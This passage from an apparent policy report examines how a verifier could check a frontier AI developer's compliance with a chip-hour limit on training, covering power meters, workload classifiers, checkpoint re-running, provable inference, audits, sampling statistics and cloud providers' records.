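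Option A counts the hours in which chips were active. The verifier then works out how many of those hours the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilization)

The declared operations leave out recomputation. A cautious verifier assumes the developer ran the work as efficiently as possible, and so sets utilization high. Suppose Developer A declares a run of 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the meters show 40 million active chip-hours. If the verifier assumes 50 percent utilization, the run accounts for only 32 million of them. If Developer A actually achieved 40 percent, it did nothing wrong but can't account for 8 million hours. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on the best utilization achievable in practice, and possibly helping the developer reach it.

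Option B estimates operations from energy. The verifier multiplies the measured energy by the number of operations the chips perform per unit of energy, choosing a high estimate when in doubt. The result includes recomputed operations, which use energy like any others. The verifier compares it with:

operations explained = declared operations × allowed ratio of hardware operations to model operations

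To be cautious here, the verifier assumes that the developer recomputed little or nothing and sets the ratio close to 1. If the developer in fact used full recomputation, two of every eight operations look unexplained. The agreement could instead set a ratio that allows some recomputation and forbid developers to exceed it.

Option C also counts active chip-hours, but the verifier looks for the physical pattern each declared job should produce, such as its rise and fall in power. An hour counts as explained only if its pattern matches a job the verifier has checked. The verifier doesn't have to guess utilization but does need a trustworthy example of each pattern. Baker and colleagues also see a risk that a developer could fit a job into fewer hours while preserving its pattern.

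The verifier can combine C with either of the other options, but combining A and B requires incompatible assumptions about training, so an honest developer can fail one of the two tests. Under Option A, the verifier assumes the highest achievable model utilization, which developers often reach by recomputing results, because storing and fetching them would slow the chips down. Under Option B, the verifier assumes that developers don't recompute. Suppose a developer can reach 40 percent model utilization with full recomputation or 35 percent without any, and the verifier assumes 40 percent under A and a ratio of 1 under B. A run with full recomputation passes A, but a quarter of its operations are unexplained under B. A run without recomputation passes B but takes about 46 million chip-hours instead of 40 million, and an eighth of those chip-hours are unexplained under A. The conflict doesn't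 arise in inference, which has no backward pass and normally needs no recomputation.

Option B is also very imprecise with power readings alone. Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy an A100 used per operation varied about 25-fold, from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules, mostly because of the number format. They also calculated how much hidden computation a perfect power meter could fail to rule out, as a share of the chips' peak output in the declared format. The worst case was 116 percent, which is possible because hidden work might use a shorter format with a higher peak rate.

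This is an upper bound that combines the most favorable conditions for a cheater, but a schedule the researchers constructed still hid at least 41 percent. When they let the verifier re-run the declared work under observed conditions and restricted the operator in other ways, the bound fell to 5.9 percent. For Developer A's 60,000 chips, 5.9 percent of peak capacity would be about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, nearly half of what its annual limit yields at 40 percent utilization. The measurements come from A100s, so the figure for H100s could differ, but power meters clearly show whether chips were busy better than they show how much arithmetic the chips did. This is another reason to set the limit in chip-hours.

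### What makes a measurement point fixed

Readings from one quarter to the next are comparable only if the meter covers the same equipment or the verifier knows exactly what changed. The Colorado River Compact names Lee Ferry as its measuring point. A compute-use agreement could similarly identify each meter by its position in the electrical system, for example on the supply side of the distribution unit in a particular rack.

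Each location needs an inventory of everything behind it. The inventory would list every chip's serial number, type, server, rack and meter, and inspectors would check a random sample. They would also look for power cables that bypass the meter and backup generators without one. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the meter readings with the site's cooling equipment and heat output.

Seals protect the meter and its connections. Tamper-evident packaging shows that someone has opened it, and is much easier to build than tamper-proof packaging, which has to prevent interference. Cameras can cover the seals between visits. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors read the logs on site under the owner's supervision, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with its own instruments. The owner could also open a random sample of the verifier's devices to check that they don't collect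 anything else.

Meter accuracy is not the main obstacle. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) describes tests on a server with four H100s that used a calibrated external meter with an accuracy of 0.07 percent plus 0.04 percent of its measuring range. The chips' built-in power sensors are less suitable. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that Nvidia's sensors update only about ten times a second and that software has typically received averages.

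Calibration still matters because a constant error accumulates. If the meters on Developer A's owned chips read 1 percent low, they can miss 438,000 chip-hours a quarter, or about 1.75 million a year. Random errors partly cancel when the verifier adds up many readings, but a constant error of 1 percent stays at 1 percent however long the averaging window is. The verifier should test each meter against a reference instrument on a set schedule. If a meter fails, the verifier should correct all its readings since the last test it passed.

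The parties also need a rule for missing readings. Suppose a meter covering 2,000 chips fails for a week. The chips could have run for up to 336,000 chip-hours. If the verifier fills the gap by assuming the chips' usual 70 percent activity, Developer A could use almost 101,000 chip-hours that go uncounted. A safer rule would count every chip behind the meter as fully in use for covered training until other evidence shows otherwise. Developer A would then want to repair the meter quickly, and readings from a working meter elsewhere on the same circuit could spare the developer a penalty when the failure is accidental.

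New chips should enter the inventory before anyone connects them to power. When a chip moves, it should stay on the old meter's account until an inspector confirms its arrival behind the new one. Otherwise, 500 chips could disappear from the records for three weeks and supply 252,000 chip-hours. Retired chips would go into sealed storage, or an inspector would witness their destruction.

### Two meters on the same circuit

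Two meters are in series when the same electricity passes through both, for example at the entrance to a hall and again at its racks. The hall reading should equal the sum of the rack readings plus a small, known loss. A meter that reads low may look normal on its own, but adding a second meter in series exposes the error because the readings don't match.

Suppose 2,000 chips and their servers draw 2.4 megawatts according to the rack meters, and 2 percent of the power is lost between the hall meter and the racks. The hall meter should read about 2.45 megawatts. If it reads 2.57, about 120 kilowatts are unexplained, enough for 100 more chips. A rack meter may be reading low, a cable may bypass it, or the hall may contain equipment not in the inventory. If the rack meters show more power than the hall meter, the hall meter may be faulty or a generator may be supplying power between the two.

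A difference between the two meters' readings doesn't show which meter is wrong. Until an inspector finds out, the verifier can use whichever reading gives the higher use. The meters should come from different manufacturers and have separate clocks and data storage, since two identical devices with the same fault would give the same wrong reading. Neither meter can detect a power source connected behind both, so inspections remain necessary.

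Other forms of tampering leave different signs. Opening a meter breaks a seal or leaves a gap in the video. Replayed readings don't change when an inspector asks the operator to switch off some equipment. If someone has deleted a job from the scheduler's log, the chips draw power while the log lists them as idle.

The agreement determines how small a discrepancy the verifier needs to detect. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes that evasion should either carry a very high risk of detection or be too small to matter. Running 100 hidden chips for a quarter would give Developer A 219,000 chip-hours, which is about 0.14 percent of its annual limit but nearly a third of what a 10²⁴ FLOP run needs. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling, Developer A's own data center draws 28 megawatts, so a 5 percent uncertainty about cooling could hide 1,000 chips in the main meter's reading.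 The second meter should therefore be as close to the racks as possible.

Published proposals for metering AI compute appear to contain neither this arrangement nor a rule for missing readings, so both would need trials.

### Tests and prototypes

In tests so far, power readings have revealed a lot about what a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data. When the researchers disguised training as inference, the classifier still detected most of it but performed much worse on one kind of disguise. An additional test recovered most of that loss. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

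Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the declared work and flagged anything that looked different. This resembles Option C and requires no examples of forbidden work to build the detector. In tests, again on one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

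One false alarm every 8.8 hours would be a problem at scale. If all 20,000 of Developer A's owned chips had such a probe, the verifier would receive over 2,200 false alarms an hour at that rate. The true rate could be much higher or lower, because the estimate rests on a single alarm and almost all of the 8.8 hours were idle time. Kimpson recorded less than half an hour of declared inference on the test day, all of it with a small model.

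The method also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 percent of later idle time, so the mistake was obvious. But when training contaminated the recording, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarms on declared work. A verifier therefore has to witness the recording. It should also repeat the recording on several days, since recordings from one day matched other days poorly, and then run known training on the chips to confirm that the monitor detects it. The known training has to resemble the declared work closely, because a faulty monitor may still detect obvious training.

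Meters farther from the chip might suffice for large runs. Training on many chips alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, which makes a data center's power draw rise and fall. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software designed to follow this rhythm even when its speed drifts. In tests using only simulated power data, the software detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in five-minute samples. It also gave false alarms in 1 percent of samples without a large run, which would mean about three a day at each meter. Other equipment with a regular cycle can also trigger the alarm. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second, so an ordinary billing meter would be too slow. These results need confirmation in a real data center.

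Larger trials have begun, and the hardware engineering firm Amodo describes two of them in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps on a rack of H200s with software that recalculates part of the declared work. The startup Lucid Computing is running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification equipment. The team controls the test plan and publishes its failures and successes. Amodo reports no accuracy figures for either project.

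| Readiness | Tools |
|---|---|
| Ready with site access | Electricity meters, chip counts, cameras, scheduler logs |
| Tested on real chips or in pilots | Classifiers using on-chip counters, clamp-on current probes, network taps |
| Tested only in simulation | Detection of training from data center power |
| Proposed or in development | Protected on-chip readings, tamper-proof server enclosures, data centers that rival states both trust |

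In May, the research organization FAR.AI co-hosted a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers. Its report, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), gives a similar picture. Many of the approaches discussed at the meeting were not ready for use at scale. According to the report, the coarse readings of analog sensors are an advantage because they are less likely to expose trade secrets. An agreement that started soon would have to rely on inspectors, electricity meters and logs. These tools could show how many chips were busy, but they would give much weaker evidence of what the chips were doing.

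### Sites without a meter

Meters can't measure compute use at a site the verifier doesn't know about. If Developer A had 5,000 chips at an undeclared site, it could use another 43.8 million chip-hours a year, over a quarter of its annual limit, even if every meter at its declared sites worked perfectly.

Records of chip production and sales are probably the best way to detect chips that a developer keeps away from the meters. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centers, because few companies make advanced chips, while developers can spread a training run over many sites. The verifier would compare the number of chips delivered to Developer A with the number listed in its inventories, held in storage, resold or destroyed, and Developer A would have to explain any shortfall. This works less well for chips sold before tracking began, and smuggled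 chips may never appear in the buyer's records.

Satellite images can show new buildings, cooling equipment and heat, and electricity companies' data can reveal large new consumers. Both are more useful for large sites than small ones. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the 5,000-chip site would draw 7 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might also use. Spreading the chips over several existing data centers would make them even harder to notice.

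People who work on a project may know about sites that leave no clear trace in images or power data. Large AI projects involve hundreds of employees, and suppliers and builders may also know where the chips went. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple to set up but are unsure how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. They suggest that the agreement require developers to send relevant employees to the verifier's office from time to time, so that a visit would not identify anyone as a whistleblower.

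## Checking what the metered compute was used for

Because the same chips can serve customers or train models, a metered total shows compliance on its own only if it is below the training limit. Developer A would then be in compliance even if it had spent every hour on training. But the company can run 131.4 million chip-hours a quarter, more than twice its 60 million cap on covered training, so the verifier has to find out how many of the hours it used went to covered training.

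Sources differ on how soon outsiders could verify whether compute is used for training or inference. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists this among the things they could verify now or in the near future. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on verifying inference, is more pessimistic and reports no known prototype good enough to give confidence that such checks would slow training substantially. Both may be right, since sorting chips roughly into training and inference is much easier than showing that nobody has hidden training among the inference.

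### Subtracting declared uses

In compute accounting, the verifier first adds up the active chip-hours at every measurement point. The developer declares what each job was for and how many chip-hours it took. The verifier checks the declarations and subtracts the ones that hold up:

unaccounted compute = metered active chip-hours − chip-hours in checked declarations

In Developer A's fifth quarter under the agreement, the meters recorded 118 million active chip-hours. The other 13.4 million chip-hours of capacity were idle. If every declaration passes its check, the accounts look like this.

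| Fifth quarter | Million chip-hours | Share of active use |
|---|---|---|
| Declared as covered training | 40 | 33.9 percent |
| Declared as serving customers | 70 | 59.3 percent |
| Unaccounted | 8 | 6.8 percent |
| **Active, according to the meters** | **118** | **100 percent** |

At 40 percent utilization, the 8 million unaccounted chip-hours could supply about 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A gap of under 7 percent could therefore be enough to train a model above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold at which EU law applies additional rules. The gap matters less for the limit itself. If all 8 million hours were covered training, the quarter's total would be 48 million, still under the quarterly cap, but the extra hours would count in every four-quarter total that includes this quarter.

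Such a gap can have innocent causes. Chips draw power while engineers test new racks, and jobs sometimes crash before the scheduler records them. Meter error also has a large effect, because the gap is a small difference between two large numbers. If the meters read 1 percent high, about 1.2 million of the 8 million hours in the gap, or 15 percent, were never used. The agreement's rules on the burden of proof determine who has to explain the gap.

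A gap of zero would not prove compliance either. Developer A could have declared 78 million chip-hours as serving instead of 70 million, and the accounts would have balanced. Subtraction reveals work that a developer leaves out of its declarations, but not work that it mislabels.

Developer A's main incentive is to mislabel training as serving. Each training hour it passes off as serving frees an hour of its allowance, whereas it gains nothing by overstating its training hours, which count in full against the limit. The verifier should therefore concentrate on the 70 million serving hours. However, the longest-studied method was designed to check training.

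### Re-running training from saved snapshots

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the approach that later proposals build on. While a model trains, the chips save occasional snapshots of its weights and record a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the snapshot. The developer also keeps a training transcript, which lists the data in the order the model saw it, the code and settings, and the saved weights. Afterwards the verifier picks a stretch between two snapshots, repeats the training from the first and checks that the result matches the second. The verifier also checks the snapshots against the hashes the chips recorded, so that the developer can't hand over the transcript of a different run.

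The method assumes that inventing a false transcript that passes would take about as much compute as honest training. That is plausible, but nobody has proved it in general. The method also needs chips that record the fingerprints reliably even if their owner tries to interfere, and protection against such tampering is still in development.

Re-running all of the training would double the compute used, so the verifier repeats a random sample. Suppose a run occupies 20,000 chips for 2,000 hours, or 40 million chip-hours, and saves a snapshot every hour. Repeating the stretch between two snapshots takes 20,000 chip-hours. A verifier with 200 H100s has 438,000 chip-hours a quarter, enough for 21 stretches if its small cluster works as efficiently as the large one. With a snapshot every six minutes, the same 200 chips could check 219 of the shorter stretches. But a model with 400 billion weights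 at two bytes each would then need 16,000 terabytes of storage for its snapshots, and more for the other values needed to resume training exactly.

Two runs of the same code can gradually diverge even if nobody cheats, because chips round their answers and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. The parties can allow for small differences, which leaves some room for cheating, or require software that always calculates in the same order, which can slow training down.

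The transcript contains most of what a developer wants to keep secret, so it also matters where the re-running takes place. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the developer keeps the evidence and gives the verifier only commitments, which fix the contents without revealing them. The verifier can later demand that the developer load a random part of the evidence into a secure environment, which releases only an answer in an agreed format. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a whole data center for this purpose. Both sides would inspect it, and it would run computations without exposing the underlying data. The report estimates that verifying rules on AI in data centers could be possible within a few years, given serious effort.

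Re-running training also gives the verifier some evidence about the rest of Developer A's compute. The transcript shows what data went into a model. If that data includes answers generated for customers, the compute hours spent generating them now count as covered training. The verifier also learns how fast the developer's code runs, which makes it harder for the developer to falsely claim low utilization, although it could still write slow code on purpose.

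### Checking that serving was really serving

The verifier could check whether customers received enough text to explain the 70 million chip-hours of serving. At two operations per weight, a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. An H100 running at 10 percent of its peak would process 500 tokens a second, so 70 million chip-hours would correspond to about 126 trillion tokens. The verifier could compare this figure with Developer A's billing records.

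The main uncertainty is again utilization. At 20 percent of peak, the same tokens would take only 35 million chip-hours, and the other 35 million could be used for something else. Chips serving customers often run far below peak because they wait for memory or for requests to arrive. The verifier could narrow the range by running the model on typical requests and timing it, but token counts will probably never be precise enough to reveal a few million hidden chip-hours.

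Classifying workloads from chip counters or power readings provides separate evidence of how the chips were used. If chips listed as serving show a training pattern for several days, the verifier has good reason to demand the job's records.

The hardest case is inference that produces attempts for reinforcement learning, which counts as covered training. No such classifier can distinguish it from serving customers, because the two differ only in who sent the request and what happened to the answer. The verifier can check account records for this kind of inference, ask a sample of customers to confirm their usage, and trace the data used to train later models.

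Privacy promises limit even these checks. Some customers pay for zero data retention, under which the company deletes their requests and the model's replies. The verifier can't re-run deleted requests, so it has to rely on token counts and account records for this traffic.

### What FlashProve can prove

Cryptographic proofs let a verifier check an answer without seeing the model that produced it. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a research prototype for such proofs. Anthropic suggests that they could help verify compliance with rules on pacing AI.

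The company serving a model first publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a fingerprint of that exact model. For any request, it can then prove that the committed model gives the returned reply to the prompt. It does this with a zkSNARK, a short cryptographic proof that reveals nothing about the weights. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the reply can check the proof on an ordinary processor.

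Anthropic tested FlashProve on a compressed version of Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. The proof only has to cover the weights that are active for each token, about 17 billion, which reduces the computation needed. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, and Help Net Security, in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, report these details.

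| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Equipment for making proofs | One H100, 24 processor cores and about 290 gigabytes of memory |
| Speed | About 110 tokens a second in batches of 24 requests, or 17 for a single request |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Preparation | About 39 minutes per model, good for some 16 million requests |
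| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

FlashProve can prove 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds when working in batches. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove that many with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

FlashProve still takes far too much compute to use on everything. At 72 times the original GPU time, proofs for all 70 million of Developer A's serving hours would take about 5 billion chip-hours, nearly ten years of the company's entire capacity. Proofs for one request in 10,000 would take about 500,000 chip-hours, which is practical. These figures are rough because Anthropic calculated the multiple by comparing FlashProve with the time a standard program takes to read a prompt. Writing a reply takes longer per token,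 so the multiple for real traffic could be lower.

A valid proof shows that a specific set of weights produces a specific reply. In Anthropic's system, this holds for a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and picks its words without randomness. Commercial services normally use floating-point arithmetic and often choose words partly at random. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position, so a mismatch is not evidence of cheating. To use proofs like these, Developer A would have to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser test that gives weaker assurance.

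FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than many real conversations contain. It works only on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The mathematical guarantees don't cover all of the software, and Help Net Security notes that the team won't promise that the paper, the formally checked protocol and the working code all describe the same system.

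Even without these limitations, a proof wouldn't show which chip produced the reply, when, or how many chip-hours it took. FlashProve makes its proofs after the fact, so the chip that makes the proof may not be the one that served the customer. A proof also doesn't show whether the same chips did other work, how the developer trained the model, or whether the developer will train another model on the reply. Most importantly for Developer A, a proof for a reply to a customer looks just like a proof for an attempt in reinforcement learning. According to Razzaq, one use Anthropic has in mind is confirming that hardware serves inference. To do that, the verifier would need to combine the proofs with meters, token counts and evidence of who the customers were.

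Proofs that take less computation may be good enough for this purpose. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the company commit to a record of the calculation and then reveal only randomly chosen parts of it. This makes the verifier less certain about each reply, but a verifier who checks only a sample of replies already accepts some uncertainty. Proofs of training are further from being usable. Most existing systems cover inference or light fine-tuning, and a training run is a long chain of steps, each of which depends on the one before.

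### Dean and Larsen's audit

Dean and Larsen's procedure, published in November 2026, relies mainly on records. They wrote it for a limit on the share of compute used to improve capabilities, but Developer A's verifier could use most of it unchanged.

First, the company logs every workload in a database, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip and the time. A research job also needs a named owner and a record of its code and datasets. For inference, the log includes the account, the model, the number of tokens, whether the output feeds into training, and the text itself, unless the company has promised to delete it. The log also links jobs to one another. If an AI agent inside the company starts an experiment, the entries for the agent and the experiment refer to each other. Without these links, a company could list the agent as harmless internal inference even though it was running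 a research program.

Second, the company converts the hours into a common unit, sorts the workloads into capabilities work and everything else, and estimates how much compute was idle. Both AI systems and people do the sorting, but the AI systems would presumably do most of it, since a large developer runs far more jobs than people could read. The auditor would therefore have to test the AI systems on jobs whose correct category is already known to the auditor.

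Third, the company publishes the result, for example every two weeks. The disclosure includes the overall allocation, the method, the conversion ratios, an estimate of the error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn at random with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used. Outsiders can then judge whether the work that the company calls harmless is in fact harmless.

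Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel that carries penalties for false statements. They would start with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires of frontier developers, then move to financial disclosures or to regulation with real penalties. They expect this to prompt a lot of internal checking, because executives and directors would want to be sure they weren't signing something false.

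For Developer A, each two-week report would cover up to about 20 million chip-hours. Reporting this often would let the verifier raise questions while staff still remembered the jobs. But a quarter lasts about six and a half reporting periods, so the log would have to record daily use for the verifier to calculate the exact quarterly total.

In the fourth step, a third-party auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen don't think the basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have a strong incentive to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even during a slowdown. That estimate assumes the additional measures are in place, so it doesn't apply to logs, disclosures and an auditor alone. A team could test their argument by trying to slip known training jobs past real auditors.

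Whether 6 percent is good enough depends on what it is a percentage of. For Developer A, 6 percent of the annual limit is 9.6 million chip-hours, while 6 percent of its yearly capacity is about 31.5 million, a fifth of the limit. The 6 percent is also a different quantity from the 6.8 percent that Developer A left unaccounted for in its fifth quarter, because a disclosure's error rate has to include mislabeled work, which doesn't show up in unaccounted compute.

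The main ways a developer can evade the check are to leave work out of the log, describe logged work falsely, split it into jobs too small to attract attention, have an outside company do it, or use the output of exempt work for training. Comparing the log with the meters addresses omitted work. Splitting does less damage under a limit on total use than under a cap on single runs, because correctly labeled pieces still count toward the total. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist develop a way to detect split or modified workloads using what cloud providers could realistically observe.

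Dean and Larsen worry most about outside compute and misclassified research. Both can happen without anyone lying outright. Staff who know a target is tight may resolve every doubtful case in the company's favor, or buy something they would otherwise have made themselves, so Dean and Larsen want companies to make explicit statements about both in their reports. They also warn that executives might lie, or that a group within the company might deceive its own leaders.

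### How many records to check

No verifier can examine every job, so the agreement has to say how many it will sample. If a fraction f of the declared hours is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, then:

chance of finding at least one false hour = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose that 3.5 million of Developer A's 70 million serving hours, or 5 percent, were really covered training. Each hour the verifier draws then has a 95 percent chance of being genuine. With 30 draws, the number of projects in Dean and Larsen's example, the chance that all are genuine is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent, so the verifier would have a 79 percent chance of catching the false declaration. It would need 59 draws for a 95 percent chance of catching it and 90 draws for 99 percent.

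| False share of 70 million serving hours | 30 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent (7 million) | 96 percent | Over 99.9 percent | Over 99.9 percent |
| 5 percent (3.5 million) | 79 percent | 99.4 percent | Over 99.9 percent |
| 1 percent (0.7 million) | 26 percent | 63 percent | 95 percent |

The size of the company hardly affects how many checks the verifier needs. Sixty checks work about as well on 700 million chip-hours as on 70 million, provided the false share is the same. Smaller violations take many more checks to catch. The 0.7 million chip-hours in the last row are enough for a run at the treaty drafts' ceiling, and the verifier would need about 300 checks to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

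These figures assume the verifier samples hours rather than jobs. If Developer A's log listed 3,000 jobs and the entry for one large job was false, sampling 30 jobs with equal probability would find it only 1 percent of the time, however many hours the job had used. The developer must also commit to the log before the sample is drawn, because otherwise it could correct the entries the verifier was about to check.

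These calculations also assume that a check always recognizes a false declaration. If it does so only half the time, 30 checks catch the 5 percent violation 53 percent of the time, and the verifier needs 119 checks instead of 59 to reach 95 percent. Checks can also fail honest declarations. If each check of an honest declaration does so 1 percent of the time, 59 checks of an honest company each quarter will produce at least one false alarm in about 45 percent of quarters. A failed check should therefore lead to a closer look at the job before any penalty.

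Repeating the checks each quarter makes persistent mislabeling more likely to be caught. If a developer mislabeled 5 percent of its serving hours every quarter, and the verifier made 30 perfect checks per quarter, the developer would escape detection for a full year only about 0.2 percent of the time.

Detecting a violation takes fewer checks than estimating its size. If 3 of 60 sampled hours were falsely declared, the best estimate is that 5 percent of the total is false, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 14 percent, or from 0.7 million to almost 10 million chip-hours. If 30 of 600 were falsely declared, the estimate would be the same, but the interval would narrow to between 2.4 million and 5 million chip-hours. The verifier could start each quarter with a small sample and draw a much larger one only if the first revealed a false declaration.

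## Compute run by cloud providers

Developer A rents two-thirds of its chips, so cloud providers already keep records of most of the compute it can use. Those records are valuable to a verifier because Developer A can't edit them. But the limit doesn't bind the cloud providers, and they often can't see what a customer's jobs do. Some also own shares in the customer or compete with it.

### Who rents from whom

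Google and Meta mostly train in their own data centers, while Anthropic and OpenAI rent huge amounts of compute. Anthropic's contracts are well documented because it filed to go public in October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. The payments are due as the providers deliver the capacity.

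EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports a total of $900.9 billion from a November 10 amendment to Anthropic's IPO filing. The total covers purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and $70.7 billion of it falls due within a year of September 30. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites an earlier Reuters figure of at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The two totals are defined differently, so the difference between them does not measure growth.

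Anthropic also rents from much younger companies. It has reportedly agreed to pay Nscale, a London data center startup founded in 2024, $45 billion over six years for 460 megawatts of capacity in West Virginia. ITPro's *Reports* adds that the site will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and open at the end of 2027, and that Nscale would not confirm the details. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, Developer A's 60,000 chips would draw 84 megawatts, less than a fifth of the West Virginia capacity. In October the two companies were discussing another deal of about $45 billion, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Nscale, Anthropic In Talks For New $45 Billion AI Cloud Deal* (2026).

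The intended user of a site can change before the chips arrive. Microsoft signed a letter of intent for the West Virginia site in March and later withdrew, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Ramps Up Infrastructure Spending Ahead Of IPO, Says Report*. A verifier who relied on announcements would have assigned the site's future chips to the wrong company.

OpenAI used to depend mainly on Microsoft for compute but now has several large suppliers. In 2025 it agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon, and it reportedly signed a contract with Oracle worth about $300 billion. These terms may have changed since.

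None of these sums shows how much compute went into training. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose the split, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Tom's Hardware estimates from the company's accounts that serving customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, and that training, research and internal use took at least 66 percent. Developer A's limit is about 30 percent of its capacity. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the estimates are shares of spending, not capacity, and some internal use might be exempt. But they suggest that a limit like Developer A's would force a real frontier developer to change its plans.

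### What an operator can do for the verifier

Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud companies could help regulate frontier AI as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. They were writing about government regulation, but cloud companies could fill the same roles under a compute-use agreement.

As a securer, the operator already employs guards, runs cameras and decides who may touch the servers, so the verifier can't install or seal a meter without the operator's cooperation. Heim and colleagues think a good operator's security, combined with careful customers, is probably adequate against opportunistic attackers but not against state-backed hackers. An agreement between rival states would therefore need stronger protection for the meters and their data than a cloud normally provides.

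The cloud provider's most useful role is keeping records. Heim and colleagues examined what data cloud providers collect for billing and maintenance, and how easily a customer could falsify it.

| Information | Does the operator collect it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and payment details | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Chips requested and hours used | Yes | Only with great difficulty, if at all |
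| Power and network use of a cluster | Yes | Yes, by changing the job, probably at some cost in speed |
| Activity of individual chips | Some operators do | Yes, by changing the job, probably at some cost in speed |
| Code, training data and settings | No | The operator normally can't inspect them |

Developer A's agreement limits chip-hours, which are also the hardest record for a customer to distort. This is another advantage of limiting chip-hours rather than FLOP.

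An operator that acts as a verifier also compares its records with the customer's declarations. In interviews with six cloud companies between October 2023 and February 2024, Heim and colleagues learned that operators often already use data on clusters and servers to understand their customers' jobs. An operator could run known jobs on each type of cluster it offers to learn what they look like in this data, then follow up when a customer's declaration doesn't match. Classifiers in published studies have reached about 95 percent accuracy, but Heim and colleagues warn that a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. It would be safer for the operator to pass on the measurements and leave the judgment to the agreement's own verifier.

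Finally, the operator can refuse to start a large job without proof of approval, stop a job, reduce the number of chips or close the account. Closing Developer A's accounts would also interrupt service to its customers, so an agreement should start with something narrower. The operator usually can't identify the model a job is running, so it can't simply block training. It could reduce the size of the customer's clusters or slow the connections between them, which would hinder large training runs more than ordinary serving. Heim and colleagues want formal rules on when an operator may act, and a way to appeal. Without such rules, an operator could use a disputed meter reading as a pretext to drop a customer.

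### Reserved and used capacity

Cloud companies rent out chips on demand, for periods as short as a few seconds, or reserve them for a customer for days, months or years. When Developer A reserves chips, the cloud company holds them for that developer even if no job is running. The agreement counts a chip as in use only while a job occupies it, so the company has to report the hours it sold separately from the hours the customer used.

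In its fifth quarter, Developer A used 40 million chip-hours for covered training across its own data center and both clouds. It had reserved 24 million chip-hours for training at Cloud One, equivalent to almost 11,000 chips for the whole quarter, but used only 20 million. The other 4 million went unused between jobs or while engineers replaced failed parts.

| Covered training, million chip-hours | Used | Reported if Cloud One counts reservations |
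|---|---|---|
| Developer A's own chips | 12 | 12 |
| Cloud One | 20 | 24 |
| Cloud Two | 8 | 8 |
| **Total** | **40** | **44** |

The second total is 10 percent too high. It is still below the quarterly cap of 60 million, but the extra 4 million would count toward every four-quarter total that includes this quarter. If Developer A used exactly 160 million chip-hours over those four quarters, the mistake alone would put it in breach.

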